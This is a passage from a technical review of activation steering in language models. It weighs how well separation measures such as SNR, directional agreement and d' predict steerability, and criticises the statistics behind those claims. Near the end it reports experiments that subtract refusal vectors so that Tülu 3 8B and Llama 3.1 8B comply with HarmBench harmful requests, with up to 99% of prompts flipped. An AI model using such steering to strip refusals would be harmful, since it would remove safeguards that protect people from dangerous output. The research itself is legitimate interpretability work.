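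Bajwa and Poesio also compared logistic regression with mean differences, for three behaviours. They steered the model's activations on a transcript, asked it whether the behaviour was present, and measured how far its answer shifted. An effect of 1 means a shift as large as the gap between real negative and positive transcripts. For deception and recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the behaviour better on unfamiliar data, but the mean difference steered better. On real high-stakes conversations, at twice the normal strength, the mean difference had an effect of 1.34 and plain logistic regression 0.32. A logistic probe that learned which tokens to weight most reached 0.68.

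For sycophancy, the order was reversed. A mean difference taken at the last token detected it best, and the probe with learned token weights steered best. But for steering, Bajwa and Poesio computed the mean difference from activations averaged over the whole reply, not from the last token, which diluted the signal from the one word that distinguished a sycophantic reply from a candid one.

Their scaling may also have favoured the mean difference. They scaled each direction so that a coefficient of 1 covered the gap between the class means, which for any other direction can only mean the gap measured along that direction. If a direction has cosine similarity c with the mean difference, a coefficient of 1 then moves activations only c² times as far along the mean difference as steering with the mean difference itself would. If c is 0.4, that is 16% as far. They also chose the layers using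 mean differences. Neither method had much practical success, because the changes in the model's answers rarely carried over to the text it wrote.

Logistic regression and CAA sometimes produce nearly the same vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two methods' vectors layer by layer. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) could not reliably improve a small model's arithmetic reasoning with either kind of vector.

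This is consistent with the correlation Braun found between d' and steering across datasets. But d' is a poor criterion for choosing between candidate vectors for one behaviour. The discriminant has the highest d' by construction, and in Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness experiments, directions close to it usually steered much worse than a mean difference that separated the classes less well.

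## How the predictors hold up across models, layers and concepts

Braun's correlations between geometry and steering came from one 2023 model at one layer. In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai ran a similar comparison on six newer models at every layer and found correlations about as strong. However, their measure of steerability and their best predictor both depend on the length of the steering vector, so some of the correlation may come from the vector's length rather than from whether it points in a good direction.

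### Six models and 38 datasets

The models were Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion), Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used 26 persona datasets from the Model-Written Evaluations, on subjects such as agreeableness, risk-seeking and moral views. They also used five truthfulness datasets, which contain true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fictional worlds and ethics, and seven safety datasets, which offer a safe and an unsafe answer to questions on topics from physical health to illegal activities.

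Bhattarai and Alhanai split each dataset in half. They built a CAA vector and calculated the geometric measures from one half, then measured the steerability slope on the other half. Each dataset at each layer counts as one observation, so the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B give 1,216 observations.

They compared the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), directional agreement and manifold capacity with a fourth measure, the intrinsic dimension of the activation differences. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to specify a point's position within a set of points. For example, points along a bent wire in three-dimensional space have an intrinsic dimension of 1. The estimator uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the points lie evenly in D dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 1/2ᴰ. This probability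 is a half on a line, a quarter on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions, so D can be estimated from the observed distances.

The table gives the range of correlations with steerability across the six models. The Pearson correlation, unlike the rank correlation, measures how closely the observations follow a straight line.

| Measure | Pearson | Rank | Pearson, controlling for layer | Pearson, controlling for dataset |
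|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.57 to 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.77 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.73 | 0.41 to 0.70 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | −0.02 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.42 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that SNR is the best predictor. SNR has a higher Pearson correlation than agreement in five of the six models, but agreement has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six, so the two are about equally good. Braun's finding about agreement carries over to newer models.

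Intrinsic dimension's poor performance as a predictor is not surprising, because it describes the shape of the scatter around the steering vector and contains no information about the vector itself. Adding the same vector to every activation difference would change the steering vector, the agreement and the SNR. The distances between the differences would stay the same, and so would their intrinsic dimension.

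### Controlling for dataset and layer

A correlation over all datasets and layers mixes the question of whether a new behaviour can be steered at all with the question of which layer to steer at once a behaviour has been chosen.

To control for layer, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both steerability and the predictor. This tests whether datasets with a higher SNR steer better at a given layer. Subtracting each dataset's average instead tests whether a dataset steers better at the layers where its SNR is higher. The correlations for SNR and agreement hold under each control, but the researchers did not apply both at once.

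The rank correlations give weaker evidence that steerability can be predicted across layers. In Qwen 3 14B, after controlling for dataset, SNR has a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with steerability but a rank correlation of only 0.43. A few observations with very high SNR and steerability could produce this gap. In that case, SNR would distinguish the best layers from the rest but would not order the rest very well.

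Results by type of dataset are broadly similar for the first three measures, but not for intrinsic dimension:

| Measure (Pearson) | Persona (26 datasets) | Safety (7) | Truthfulness (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.58 to 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.90 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Directional agreement | 0.52 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.29 to −0.07 | 0.40 to 0.62 | 0.19 to 0.55 |

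A higher intrinsic dimension goes with worse steering in the persona datasets and with better steering in the other two groups. The overall correlation does not show this reversal, since it is positive even though two thirds of the datasets are persona datasets. Because the sign depends on the subject, intrinsic dimension is not a useful predictor for a new behaviour.

The high correlations for safety and truthfulness come from few datasets. With five datasets and 32 layers, most of the variation is between layers, and some of it is easy to predict because a model has usually not yet computed anything that distinguishes the two answers at very early layers, so both SNR and steerability are low there. The persona results depend more on differences between behaviours and are the weakest of the three for both SNR and agreement.

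### Choosing a layer

Bhattarai and Alhanai also compared the layer where steering worked best on average with the layer where each predictor correlated best with steerability across datasets. These layers were at most four apart in five of the six models for agreement, and in four of the six for SNR. In Qwen 3 14B, steering worked best at layer 25, but both predictors correlated best with steerability at layer 38.

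This comparison shows where the predictors work best, but not whether they pick the right layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tests this directly, using d' in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. A full search over 22 layers and five multipliers takes 110 steered runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d' takes 5 runs, and trying the three highest takes 15. The table shows the median share of the full search's improvement that each shortcut kept, across five behaviours in the three models.

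| Task and source of the training activations | Layer with highest d' | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, end of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Three layers are therefore usually enough, though some misses were much larger than the medians. When the vectors came from the end of the prompt, steering Llama towards hallucination scored 0.44 out of 1 at the layer with the highest d', compared with 0.97 at the best layer. On multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, steering Llama at the top layers made it less sycophantic than it was without steering.

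The researchers compared d' with the full search but not with a simple rule such as always using layer 14. In Llama and Qwen, nearly all the best layers for multiple-choice questions were between 11 and 18, so a fixed layer might have done well too.

### How much data there really is

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so SNR and steerability change gradually from layer to layer. Measurements from 32 neighbouring layers on one dataset therefore contain much less information than measurements from 32 separate datasets would.

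For SNR in Llama 3.1 8B, Bhattarai and Alhanai report a correlation of 0.69 with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.74. The standard formula gives 0.66 to 0.72 if all 1,216 combinations of dataset and layer are independent, but 0.48 to 0.83 if there are only 38 independent observations, one per dataset. Their narrow interval suggests that they resampled individual combinations. Resampling whole datasets, with all their layers, would give a more realistic interval.

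Even 38 may be too high, because some of the persona datasets are closely related. Three test for a desire to persuade people to be less harmful, more helpful or more honest, and another two test for opposite attitudes to risk.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, had the same problem with a different layer-by-layer predictor. Billa shuffled the steering results among the layers of each concept 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the real one. However, two unrelated quantities can easily be correlated if both change smoothly with depth, and Billa acknowledges that shuffling does not preserve this similarity between neighbouring layers.

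### Vector length on both sides of the correlation

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that SNR predicts steerability because it shows how closely the steering vector matches the behaviour's true direction. A less interesting possible explanation is the length of the vector.

They add multiples of the unnormalised vector s. To first order, the steerability slope is

S ≈ |s| q,

where q is the effect on the mean logit difference of moving one unit in the steering direction. A good direction has a large q. SNR is |s|²/V, where V is the total within-class variance of the two classes. Both quantities contain |s|, so they can be correlated even if SNR has nothing to do with q.

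For example, suppose two datasets both have V = 100 and q = 0.25, but their steering vectors have lengths 2 and 4. Their SNRs are 0.04 and 0.16, and their slopes are 0.5 and 1. The dataset with the higher SNR has the higher steerability, even though both directions are equally good. Doubling the multiplier for the first vector would remove the difference.

Logarithms show how large this effect could be:

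- log S = log |s| + log q
- log SNR = 2 log |s| − log V.

Suppose log |s|, log q and log V vary independently across datasets, each with variance v. Then log S and log SNR have variances 2v and 5v and covariance 2v. Their correlation is 2/√10, or about 0.63, even though SNR is by assumption unrelated to the quality of the direction. If the logarithms follow normal distributions, the rank correlation is about 0.61, just below the observed range of 0.62 to 0.79. This shows that the shared length |s| could produce most of the observed correlation, but it doesn't estimate the real effect, because the equal variances are arbitrary.

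Agreement has a similar problem, because it too rises with the length of s relative to the individual activation differences.

### The ablation

Bhattarai and Alhanai separately correlated the numerator and denominator of SNR with steerability, using only the persona datasets. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the rank correlation.

| Model | Squared length alone | Within-class variance alone | SNR |
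|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 / 0.64 | −0.24 / −0.57 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 / 0.62 | −0.23 / −0.59 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 / 0.74 | −0.12 / −0.59 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 / 0.54 | −0.17 / −0.44 | 0.76 / 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 / 0.49 | −0.19 / −0.30 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 / 0.44 | −0.25 / −0.31 | 0.65 / 0.63 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, the length of the vector alone predicts steerability nearly as well as SNR, and in Qwen 3 4B its Pearson correlation is higher. Longer vectors also tend to steer more strongly in the Llama models, where the rank correlations for length are 0.49 and 0.44. Their Pearson correlations for length are close to zero, while those for SNR are 0.70 and 0.65. Some very long vectors with ordinary effects could explain why the Pearson correlations for length are lower than the rank correlations.

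The Llama results don't rule out the length explanation, because the effect of adding a vector depends on its length relative to the activation. Suppose activations at a late layer are ten times as large as at an early one, but otherwise identical, and the rest of the network responds only to relative changes. The steering vector is then ten times as long at the late layer, but moving the activation by one unit has a tenth of the effect, so the slope is the same at both layers. SNR is also the same, because its numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 100. Absolute length would then be a poor predictor across layers, while relative length, which SNR measures, could still produce the correlation.

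### What unit-length vectors would show

A direct test would be to rescale all the steering vectors at a single layer to the same length and measure the slopes again. The slopes would then differ only because of q. If SNR still predicted them, a higher SNR would indicate a better direction. If the correlation disappeared, SNR would mainly indicate how large a multiplier each vector needs, which helps in setting the strength but is of little use for predicting whether steering can work. Bhattarai and Alhanai do not report such a test.

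Dividing the existing slopes by |s| would give a rough answer without new steering experiments. But if the logit difference levels off under strong steering, longer vectors will have a smaller effect per unit of length, and the division will make SNR look worse than it is.

To compare models fairly, Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each push relative to the length of the activation. They found that the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a push that is very large in Llama would be negligible in Gemma.

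Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show that unnormalised vectors can distort comparisons between models. They steered Qwen 3 models of different sizes towards concepts such as Paris, using raw vectors with the same multiplier and relative layer throughout. The probability of the target word rose more in larger models, which made steerability appear to emerge with scale. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear dependence on model size, so the same multiplier gave each model a different steering strength relative to its activations.

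Wu and colleagues then set every push to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, and measured the target's log-probability relative to a control such as Tokyo. The estimated effect still rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, but the trend was no longer significant (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73). Correcting the outcome measure alone, or the choice of layer and strength alone, also removed the significant trend.

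Braun and colleagues found a correlation between agreement and the share of anti-steerable prompts. This correlation avoids the length problem, but it comes only from Llama 2 7B Chat. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure reversals.

### Other evidence for and against

*Sweep Less, Steer More* provides a small replication in which vector length matters less, because a short vector could get a larger multiplier. The researchers used separate validation questions to choose the best multiplier for each vector from 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Three of the five behaviours (myopic-reward, corrigibility and hallucination) had a maximum d' of at least 5 in every model. The other two, survival instinct and sycophancy, stayed at 2.5 or below.

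On multiple-choice questions, steering at the best layer raised the share of target answers by an average of 48 percentage points for the first three behaviours and 20 for the other two. Different starting points do not explain the gap, because the first group gained 86% of the maximum possible increase and the second gained 45%. This supports d' as a predictor across behaviours in newer models, though five behaviours is a very small sample.

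In Braun's data, myopic-reward steered badly even though its activations were well separated. In the three newer models, it had the highest d' of the five behaviours, and steering raised the share of impatient answers from 24–68% to 92–100%. The earlier failure may have been due to the older model, or to using one layer and one multiplier for every dataset.

The main negative result is still Bas and Novak's Pearson correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, far below the correlations for SNR, so chance is not a good explanation for the disagreement.

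But they used a different predictor, and they scored how strongly the steered answers expressed the trait, not how much steering increased it. A behaviour that the unsteered model already shows would therefore score well even if steering did nothing. Their result is a good reason not to rely on the raw gap between positive and negative examples, but it isn't a failed replication of the other measures.

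Billa predicted steering success from the accuracy of the logit lens, which uses the model's output layer to turn intermediate activations into token predictions. Across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, similar group sizes and consistent wording, this accuracy had a rank correlation with steering success of between 0.86 and 0.91. Across sets that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18. Bhattarai and Alhanai's datasets vary in subject but all use multiple-choice questions, so the correlations in their study may also be higher than for a more mixed collection.

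### From a correlation to a forecast

A correlation of 0.75 sounds strong, but a user needs to know how often a forecast for one new dataset will be right. If SNR and steerability are jointly normal with correlation r, a dataset in the lower half on SNR is also in the lower half on steerability with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π,

where the arcsine is in radians.

| Correlation | Chance that the forecast half is right |
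|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.65 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

At a correlation of r = 0.75, the forecast is right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With only 38 independent datasets, the 95% interval for the correlation would be about 0.57 to 0.86, which corresponds to being right 69% to 83% of the time.

Forecasts are more reliable for extreme values. A dataset one standard deviation below average on SNR has a 13% chance of above-average steerability. Identifying the least steerable datasets is harder. If a user rejected the sixth of datasets with the lowest SNR, about 58% of the rejected datasets would be among the least steerable sixth, and about 42% of the least steerable sixth would be kept.

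Under the same model, knowing a dataset's SNR reduces the standard deviation of the forecast error for steerability by only a third, from 1 to √(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.66 in units of steerability's standard deviation. For a dataset with average SNR, the 95% range for steerability still extends 1.3 standard deviations either side of the average.

These figures assume normal distributions, but the gaps between Pearson and rank correlations suggest that the actual distributions are not normal. The figures also describe how datasets rank rather than whether steering fails, since half the datasets would fall in the lower half even if steering worked well on all of them.

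Steering a small model first is a simple alternative to geometric predictors. It might predict the result in a larger model about as well as SNR does, because datasets ranked similarly by steerability in the two models that Tan and colleagues tested (rank correlation 0.77). The spread of steerability within a dataset was less consistent between the two models, so the small model would be less informative about individual prompts.

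### What a usable predictor still needs

To decide whether to use a steering vector, an operator needs a threshold set before seeing the steering results, and a correlation doesn't provide one. If steerability were ten times SNR in one group of datasets and twice SNR in another, the correlation would be perfect within each group, but steerability at the same SNR would be five times as high in the first. Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of 0.76 across all six models together, about the same as within single models, so the relationship probably doesn't vary that much between their models. But they didn't choose a threshold on some datasets and test it on others.

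Billa proposes thresholds for the logit-lens predictor. If its accuracy is below 0.05 at every layer, Billa advises against steering with a mean-difference vector. If it exceeds 0.1 at some layer, steering is probably viable. Billa set these values on three models and checked them on two others. This is a suitable test of whether the thresholds work for a new model, but not for a new concept, because all five models were tested on the same concepts.

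A threshold may also stop working when the method of collecting activations changes. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, vectors for open-ended text had a maximum d' between 15.6 and 29.3 when the activations came from the end of the prompt. The maximum was 6.9 with averages over the response and 4.0 with the last token of the response. The best steering scores, averaged over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, were 0.95, 0.89 and 0.71 respectively. The three methods rank the same by maximum d' and by steering score, but a d' of 6 would be near the maximum for response averages and far below it for end-of-prompt activations.

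The predictor must also be chosen without using the test data. Wu and colleagues searched one model for single neurons that responded selectively to a concept. These neurons had a d' of about 6 on the data used to find them, but only about 2 on new data. Trying several geometric measures at dozens of layers and reporting the best combination could inflate the results in the same way.

Open-ended text needs separate testing because Bhattarai and Alhanai measured only the logits of the answer options. They point out that better separation might improve steerability while making the text less fluent. The layer results for d' are encouraging, but choosing a layer for a behaviour that can be steered is easier than recognising a behaviour that can't.

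The studies of SNR, agreement and d' also included no models larger than 14 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues found that steering had significant effects in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, but they did not test whether the geometry of the activations predicted which concepts would steer well.

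## Explanations of why separation goes with steerability

When a new dataset scores badly on agreement or SNR, the best response depends on why those scores correlate with how well steering works. Braun argues that one fixed vector is too simple to control some behaviours, so the user would need a different method. Bhattarai and Alhanai argue that poorly separated data give a vector that points in the wrong direction, so better data could help. All three also concede that some unmeasured property may cause both the scores and the steering results, in which case raising the scores might not improve steering.

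### One fixed vector for every prompt

Braun treats steering as a function that should turn a negative activation into a positive one and leave unrelated information in it unchanged. CAA allows only functions of the form a + λs, which make the same change to every activation. A more flexible family of functions could make different changes in different contexts, but with a few hundred examples it might also fit accidents of the data. A simple family avoids that danger, but it may contain no function that does the job. His argument runs as follows:

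1. The activation difference of a contrast pair approximates the change that would produce the target behaviour on that prompt.
2. One vector can replace all these changes only if they have similar directions and lengths.
3. In datasets that steer badly, the lengths are similar but the directions are not.
4. These behaviours therefore need a more flexible method than a fixed vector.

The third step is a measurement, but the second requires more than steering seems to need. The mean difference s is the fixed vector that best fits the individual differences in squared distance. If those differences are equally long, s leaves about 1 − A² of their squared length unexplained. That share is 96% in the six least steerable datasets, where agreement A averages 0.19, and still 77% in the six most steerable ones, where the standard vector moves more than 80% of prompts in the right direction. Most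 of what the vector misses in the most steerable datasets must therefore have little to do with the answer.

The first step is the weakest because activation differences also reflect the answer letter and the wording of the options. Agreement between the differences can therefore be low even if a single direction represents the behaviour.

Braun's explanation would be right if the behaviour's own direction changed with context. For example, if it is v on 70% of questions and −v on the other 30%, the mean difference is 0.4v, the agreement is 0.4, and steering reverses 30% of prompts. More generally, if the later layers respond to the direction of each prompt's own activation difference, the share of reversed prompts should equal the share of differences with a negative cosine. For the six most steerable datasets, that share would have to be about 17.5%, with an average cosine of 0.48. If the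 cosines are spread symmetrically around their average, another 17.5% would have to exceed 0.96, which is almost perfect alignment. Anyone with the stored activations could check this without steering the model again.

Braun found similar lengths within each dataset, but prompts may still need different steering strengths because the strength needed to change an answer also depends on the later layers.

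### The feature-recovery hypothesis

Bhattarai and Alhanai assume that a behaviour does have one true direction, v₀, and define feature recovery as the cosine between the steering vector and that direction:

π = s·v₀ / |s|.

Their hypothesis is that steering works to the extent that s approximates v₀, and that SNR and agreement predict steering because they track π. Nobody knows v₀ in a real language model, so they tested the idea on artificial activations of the form

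a = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …,

where the other vᵢ are background features. Only k of the background strengths βᵢ are non-zero in any one activation, and a random draw decides which. The active ones have a mean of 3. The target strength α has a mean of 3 + Δ/2 in the positive class and 3 − Δ/2 in the negative class, with the same spread as the background strengths, so the target does not stand out by its size.

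The researchers used spaces of 512 to 5,120 dimensions with 1, 10 or 100 features per dimension. They set k between 20 and 120 and capped the overlap ε between any two features at values from 0.04 to 0.24. This gave 300 structures, which they ran with five gaps Δ from 0.2 to 1.8 and four random seeds, for a total of 6,000 runs with 400 contrast pairs each.

They compared feature recovery with two other possible explanations: that the measures track the number of active features, or that they track how much the features overlap. The table gives the rank correlations.

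| Measure | Recovery (π) | Active features (k) | Overlap (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.91 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Directional agreement | 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.43 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.42 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

SNR and agreement, the two best predictors of steerability in real models, are also the two that track recovery. Within a single structure, their median correlation with recovery is 0.92. But only the gap and the seed vary within a structure, and a wider gap raises both SNR and recovery. Intrinsic dimension's correlation with recovery disappears within a structure (median 0.006).

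### Why the synthetic correlation is so high

These results follow almost entirely from how the researchers built the data. The background features have the same distribution in both classes, so their contributions to the two class means differ only by chance. The steering vector is therefore

s = Δv₀ + e,

where e is sampling error. Let V be the total within-class variance of the two classes, and n the number of pairs. If the two members of a pair have independent backgrounds, the expected squared length of e is V/n. (They must be independent here, because a shared background would cancel and recovery would be perfect in every run.)

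In a space with many dimensions, e is nearly perpendicular to v₀, so |s|² ≈ Δ² + V/n. Recovery is then

π ≈ Δ/√(Δ² + V/n) = √(1 − V/(n|s|²)) = √(1 − 1/(n × SNR)).

Because n was fixed at 400, recovery depended only on SNR and chance, so a very high rank correlation was guaranteed. Chance matters most at the smallest gap, where the random error in the average of α is about half as large as the gap. Agreement must give nearly the same ranking as SNR, because A² ≈ SNR/(1 + SNR) when the two members of a pair are unrelated.

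The weaker correlations have the same source. V is roughly proportional to k, so SNR falls as more features become active. Ranking the 20 combinations of Δ and k by Δ²/k gives a correlation of −0.40 with k, not far from the reported −0.33. Overlap has no effect because overlapping background features still have the same average in both classes.

The formula also shows what happens with more data. If each strength has a variance of 2, V is about 22k, mostly because features switch on and off between activations. Recovery is then roughly:

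| Active features (k) | Gap (Δ) | 400 pairs | 4,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 120 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 120 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Every row approaches 1 eventually. In this experiment, poor recovery is always sampling error, and adding pairs always cures it.

### Stable vectors that still steer badly

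Sampling error alone does not explain why real steering vectors fail. Most of the vectors Braun tested were already stable at 150 pairs. The earlier convergence formula gives an expected cosine between a vector from 250 pairs and the vector from unlimited data of about 0.99 for the six most steerable datasets and 0.95 for the six least steerable. If unlimited data would give the right direction, sampling error would reduce the effect per unit of length of the least steerable datasets' vectors by only about 5%, but these vectors move about half of all prompts the wrong way.

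If poor recovery causes these failures, then, the vectors must be converging on the wrong direction. Suppose that with unlimited data s approaches bv₀ + c, where b is the average change in the behaviour's strength and c is a consistent difference unrelated to the behaviour, such as the smaller sum in myopic-reward. If c is perpendicular to v₀,

π = b/√(b² + |c|²) and SNR = (b² + |c|²)/V.

The number of pairs no longer appears, and the confound c raises SNR but lowers recovery. With b = 1 and V = 25, a dataset without a confound has an SNR of 0.04 and perfect recovery. A confound of length 2 raises the SNR to 0.2 and lowers recovery to 0.45, so ranking the datasets by SNR would put the worse one first.

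The synthetic experiment excluded such cases by giving the background the same distribution in both classes. The hypothesis could still be right about real data. If confounds are about equally large in most datasets and b varies a lot, SNR and recovery will both rise with b. Testing this would require an artificial dataset in which some background features also differ on average between the two classes.

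The experiment also has no outputs, so it tests whether separation tracks recovery but not whether recovery makes steering work. Even a perfectly recovered direction steers reliably only if the later layers respond to it the same way on every prompt. And if the behaviour has no single direction, as in Braun's explanation, there is no v₀ to recover.

### The shortest step across a boundary

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, offer a geometric reason why the mean difference should steer well when the classes are separable. They build it from examples in the model's own fine-tuning data and call the result a genesis vector. Their theorem makes two assumptions about the activations on these data:

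- The density of all activations, with both classes together, is constant on ellipsoids around their common mean, as it is for a normal distribution.
- A flat boundary perpendicular to one axis of these ellipsoids, u, has every positive activation on one side and every negative one on the other.

Reflecting an activation along any other axis changes neither its density nor its class. Within each class, the components along those axes therefore average to zero, so the difference between the class means runs along u. The shortest step across the boundary also runs along u, since u is perpendicular to it. A step at an angle θ to u must be 1/cos θ times as long to cross, so a vector 60 degrees off must be twice as long.

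Many of the datasets that matter here don't meet the proof's assumptions. Where steering works badly, the classes tend to overlap along the mean difference, which violates the second assumption. Where an empty gap separates the classes, as in corrigible-neutral-HHH, the first assumption fails because it requires the density to be constant on each ellipsoid. Any ellipsoid that reaches the class beyond the gap also passes through the gap, where the density is zero, so the density would have to be zero on the whole ellipsoid. The proof also doesn't use the fact that the model trained on the examples, so it applies equally to any other data that meet the assumptions.

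Most importantly, the boundary separates examples by their labels in the dataset, and the model's behaviour does not necessarily change at that boundary. In one comparison, the steered model refused 91% of one group of prompts labelled as refusals and 80% of another.

### Whether crossing the boundary changes the output

Bodin and colleagues tested refusal vectors from seven safety datasets on Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. They scaled the vectors to the same length, then subtracted each one on harmful requests and added it on harmless ones, at a range of strengths. A prompt counted as flipped if, at some strength, the model switched between refusing and complying and still wrote coherent text. A vector's steerability score is the share of prompts it flipped, averaged over subtraction and addition.

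Vectors from the three datasets in Tülu's training data scored 0.96 on average, and those from the other four scored 0.89. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of the seven, the averages were 0.91 and 0.82. The advantage was slightly larger in Llama, the control, so these three datasets may simply provide better contrasts. Direction clearly matters, because a random vector scored only 0.18 in Tülu and 0.08 in Llama.

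Crossing the midpoint between the classes usually seems not to have been enough to change the model's answer. Subtracting half the unscaled vector moves the average refusal activation to that midpoint. But on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the median prompt flipped only after 1.2 to 2.4 vector lengths were subtracted in Tülu and 1.1 to 2.5 in Llama, depending on the dataset. These medians leave out prompts that never flipped. HarmBench requests may, however, start further on the refusal side than the average training example.

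Better vectors did not flip prompts with noticeably shorter steps either. In Tülu, the median flip on HarmBench came at a strength of 5 or 6 for all seven vectors, but the best vector flipped 99% of harmful requests across two benchmarks and the worst 46%. The main difference was how many prompts flipped before the text broke down. The researchers scored only whole-number strengths, which could hide small differences in step length.

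These results also give some evidence that SNR's link with steerability isn't just an effect of longer vectors pushing harder. When every vector was scaled to the same length, the original length had a rank correlation with steerability of just 0.11 in Tülu and 0.39 in Llama. Length therefore seems to be a poor guide to the quality of these directions, though seven datasets about one behaviour are too few to settle the matter.

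### A common cause

Braun suggests that agreement and good steering may both result from a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai likewise acknowledge that an unknown third variable could cause both feature recovery and steerability.

Agreement cannot make a vector work by itself, because shuffling the pairs changes the agreement but not the vector. The practical question is whether changing the data to raise agreement or separation also improves steering. In Braun's experiments, adding instructions to the training prompts sharply raised agreement but did not make steering reliable.

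Bodin and colleagues provide another partial test. They ranked examples by several scores meant to show whether a model had trained on them, and built vectors from the 128 highest- or lowest-ranked examples of each class. Separately, they measured how selecting the top or bottom third of each dataset changed d' along the full dataset's mean difference.

| Model and ranking score | d', top third | d', bottom third | Steerability, top 128 | Steerability, bottom 128 |
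|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, match with the model's preferred tokens | 3.44 | 3.02 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Tülu, least likely tokens | 3.19 | 3.27 | 0.974 | 0.941 |
| Tülu, comparison with a model trained without safety data | 3.13 | 3.36 | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| Llama, match with the model's preferred tokens | 2.62 | 2.81 | 0.885 | 0.937 |
| Llama, least likely tokens | 1.99 | 3.41 | 0.489 | 0.915 |

Random selections had a d' of about 3.30 and a steerability of 0.966 in Tülu, and 2.75 and 0.943 in Llama. In Llama, the selection with much lower separation steered much worse, but the one with much higher separation steered no better than a random selection. In Tülu, the better-separated selection steered slightly worse in two of three cases.

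The comparison is rough because d' and the steering results come from different sets of examples. In the worst selection, 41 of the refusals but only 5 of the compliant answers also came from one dataset, so the vector partly reflected the difference between text sources. This confound alone could have made it a poor steering direction.

The model's later computation could also be a common cause. Billa found that steering had almost no effect at layers where the model was highly sensitive to small changes in the activation. The logit-lens predictor also had low accuracy at these layers. An unstable layer could therefore make a concept hard both to read and to steer.

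Billa analysed prompts on which steering failed and found that the most common type, which made up 30 to 90% of failures, had activations that projected negatively onto the steering direction. Billa concludes that the model does not encode the concept on those prompts, but the projection alone does not establish this, because a prompt that does not yet show a behaviour should start on the negative side.

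### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

The most direct way to test whether the behaviour has no single controlling direction, or has one that the contrast data fail to find, is to compute the gradient g(x), which takes one backward pass per prompt. If such a direction exists, the gradients should largely agree across prompts, and a vector along their average should steer new prompts reliably. If many gradients oppose the average, even that vector will steer many prompts the wrong way. The test should also use free text or different answer labels, because the gradient might only favour a particular answer letter.

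Removing a suspected confound would test recovery. In myopic-reward, for example, the sooner reward could be 1,000 cents and the later one 100 dollars, so the impatient answer no longer has the smaller number. If the model's response to small numbers was distorting the vector, steering should improve even if SNR falls.

If Braun's explanation is right, more flexible methods should help most in datasets with low agreement. He mentions MiMiC, which replaces the activation a with Wa + b, choosing the matrix W and the vector b to match the mean and covariance of the target class. In 4,096 dimensions, W has 16.8 million entries, far too many to determine from 250 pairs without further restrictions. A simpler test would be to build a separate vector for each topic in a dataset and compare these with vectors built from random groups of the same size. If the topic vectors steer better on new prompts,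 that would suggest that the direction depends on context.

Testing for a common cause is harder. Braun considers a full test infeasible because nobody can identify or control the true representation of a behaviour in a language model. An experimenter could run a narrower test by freezing a model up to the steered layer and fine-tuning only the later layers on data unrelated to the behaviour. On the same texts, activations at the steered layer would stay the same, and so would agreement, d' and SNR. Any change in steerability would therefore come from the later layers.

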